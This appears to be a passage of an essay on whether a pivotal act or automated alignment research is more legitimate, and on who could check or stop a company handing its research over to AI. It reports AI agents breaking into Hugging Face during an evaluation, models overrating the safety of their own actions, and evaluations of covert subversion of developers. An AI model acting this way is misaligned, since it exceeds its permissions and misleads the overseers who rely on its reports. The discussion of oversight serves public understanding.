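The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force or a single actor. One defender usually imagined something like the fast copies of human researchers described on Arbital, who would then design an AI with good values. A group could do this without touching anyone else's property. If another project threatened to destroy the world in the meantime, the group would have to finish first or honestly persuade people to hold off. This version avoids most of what Critch objects to, but a few people would still choose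 the values of an AI that shaped everyone's future.

### Is research more legitimate?

Automated alignment research looks much better by these standards. A company can lawfully train models and run experiments on its own computers, and it can publish the results for others to check. Competitors have no reason to fear an alignment paper, so most of Critch's argument about intentions doesn't apply.

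These advantages have limits. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, so a company's research can violate other people's property without anyone intending it. Companies also don't publish everything outsiders would need to check their claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that section of Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how the company's own models were being used.

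The larger objection is that the company chooses a risk for everyone. If it builds a successor with a 1% chance of killing all humans, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, and hardly any of the people at risk had a say. The company also decides whether the evidence of safety is good enough, although it stands to profit from saying yes. The calculation about ten organizations applies here too, because any developer can approve a misaligned successor by mistake without the others' agreement.

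After a hand-off, people would no longer meaningfully make that judgement. Transformer describes a study in which language models rated their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. The operators of a pivotal act would at least choose the act themselves, even if they were few and unelected. In this respect, a research programme that ends in a full hand-off may be less accountable than a pivotal act.

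One critic of automated alignment research, who calls it alignment bootstrapping, thinks companies have not been honest about it. The critic argues that they admit they can't align superintelligence themselves, then propose to do it with an untried method, on a problem of unknown difficulty. The critic compares this to NASA planning a Moon landing before the invention of metalworking, and reporting good progress because its rockets are now made of oak instead of maple.

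The critic has more respect for the defence that a less careful company will build superintelligence anyway. But the critic thinks a company that believes this should say that its plan is frighteningly risky, that it would rather coordinate and slow down, and that it would support a global halt until somebody proves superintelligence safe. When companies leave this out, the critic argues, the public underestimates the danger and coordination becomes harder.

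By late 2026, Amodei and OpenAI had both called for limits on the pace of AI development, which meets part of this demand. But Amodei considers a complete pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so he couldn't honestly say he would prefer one. The critic has a better case for asking companies to state how likely they think their plan is to fail, because people who bear a risk have a strong claim to know how large its creators think it is, whether or not those creators want a halt.

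### From pivotal acts to international agreements

In 2017, MIRI hoped that a minimal aligned AGI would end the acute risk period. It now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a paper by its Technical Governance Team compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The team found only one without an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe. In it, humanity builds an "off switch" (the ability to monitor and restrict AI development) and then probably uses it to halt frontier development for a long time. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an off switch would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to strictly limit the most powerful general systems if they decided to, without shutting down all AI (openparliament.ca).

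The team has also drafted an example treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks. Countries would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify that others were doing the same. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, and concede that the political will does not yet exist.

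MIRI says it wants a treaty because alignment is difficult. In a May 2026 summary of the proposal, it argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The defender who had imagined copying human minds gave a similar reason in an online discussion. They no longer thought alignment was tractable enough for humanity to rely on an aligned AI to prevent extinction, and wanted to slow AI down and work on enhancing human abilities instead. In giving these reasons, neither MIRI nor the former defender admitted that a pivotal act would have been illegitimate. Another participant was willing to consider less consensual options if agreements failed, and the former defender asked how anyone would know in time that the agreements had failed.

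A treaty can also involve force. One of its drafters, Abecassis, describes the proposal as a defensive military coalition and gives historical examples of former enemies who joined forces against an urgent threat. A country that refused to stop could therefore face something much like a pivotal act. But unlike the target of a company acting in secret, that country would know the rules in advance and could negotiate over them, and the decision to use force would rest with many governments instead of one company.

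### What outsiders can check

Without a treaty, the public depends on weaker checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm behind Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of protection that the companies agreed to:

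- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and that the board committee is responsible for getting problems fixed. So if an auditor concludes that a hand-off is unsafe, the company's directors decide what to do. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

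State laws have more force. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws that require safety plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. In October, California created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Such laws can expose a company that has poor evidence for its safety claims. But an audit requirement would prevent a hand-off only if the company had to wait for the auditor's approval.

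Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, can see the most. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

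METR soon used this freedom to contradict Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic cut some of the evidence, so readers could not fully check who was right.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need the company's permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, that Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

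OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Lasts four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
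| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get valuable material, including source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen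 these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Even with better access, outsiders would have to judge more research than people can read. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If outsiders need AI to check a company's AI, the public has to trust the AI doing the checking as well.

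### Who could stop a hand-off?

None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power to stop a hand-off. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but METR can only publish its opinion. Publishing may still put pressure on a company through its investors, its staff or the government, provided the report comes out before the hand-off.

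A court could do more. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and asked a judge to order the company to change its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI company has found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has yet ruled on the claims. The state sued four months after the attack, and a similar delay after a failed hand-off could make a court's intervention far too late.

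To prevent a company from handing its research over to AI, a public authority would need the power to refuse permission beforehand. The federal rules that Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November could provide something like this if they covered AI that companies use internally. Rules that applied only to public releases would miss a hand-off, because it can happen without one. The hand-off can also be gradual, so lawmakers would have to define when a company needs permission, for example before it lets an AI approve the training of its own successor.

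Inspectors would then need to see how the company uses its models day to day. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI includes checking whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. A regulator would want this kind of evidence, but Apollo has no authority to make OpenAI wait.
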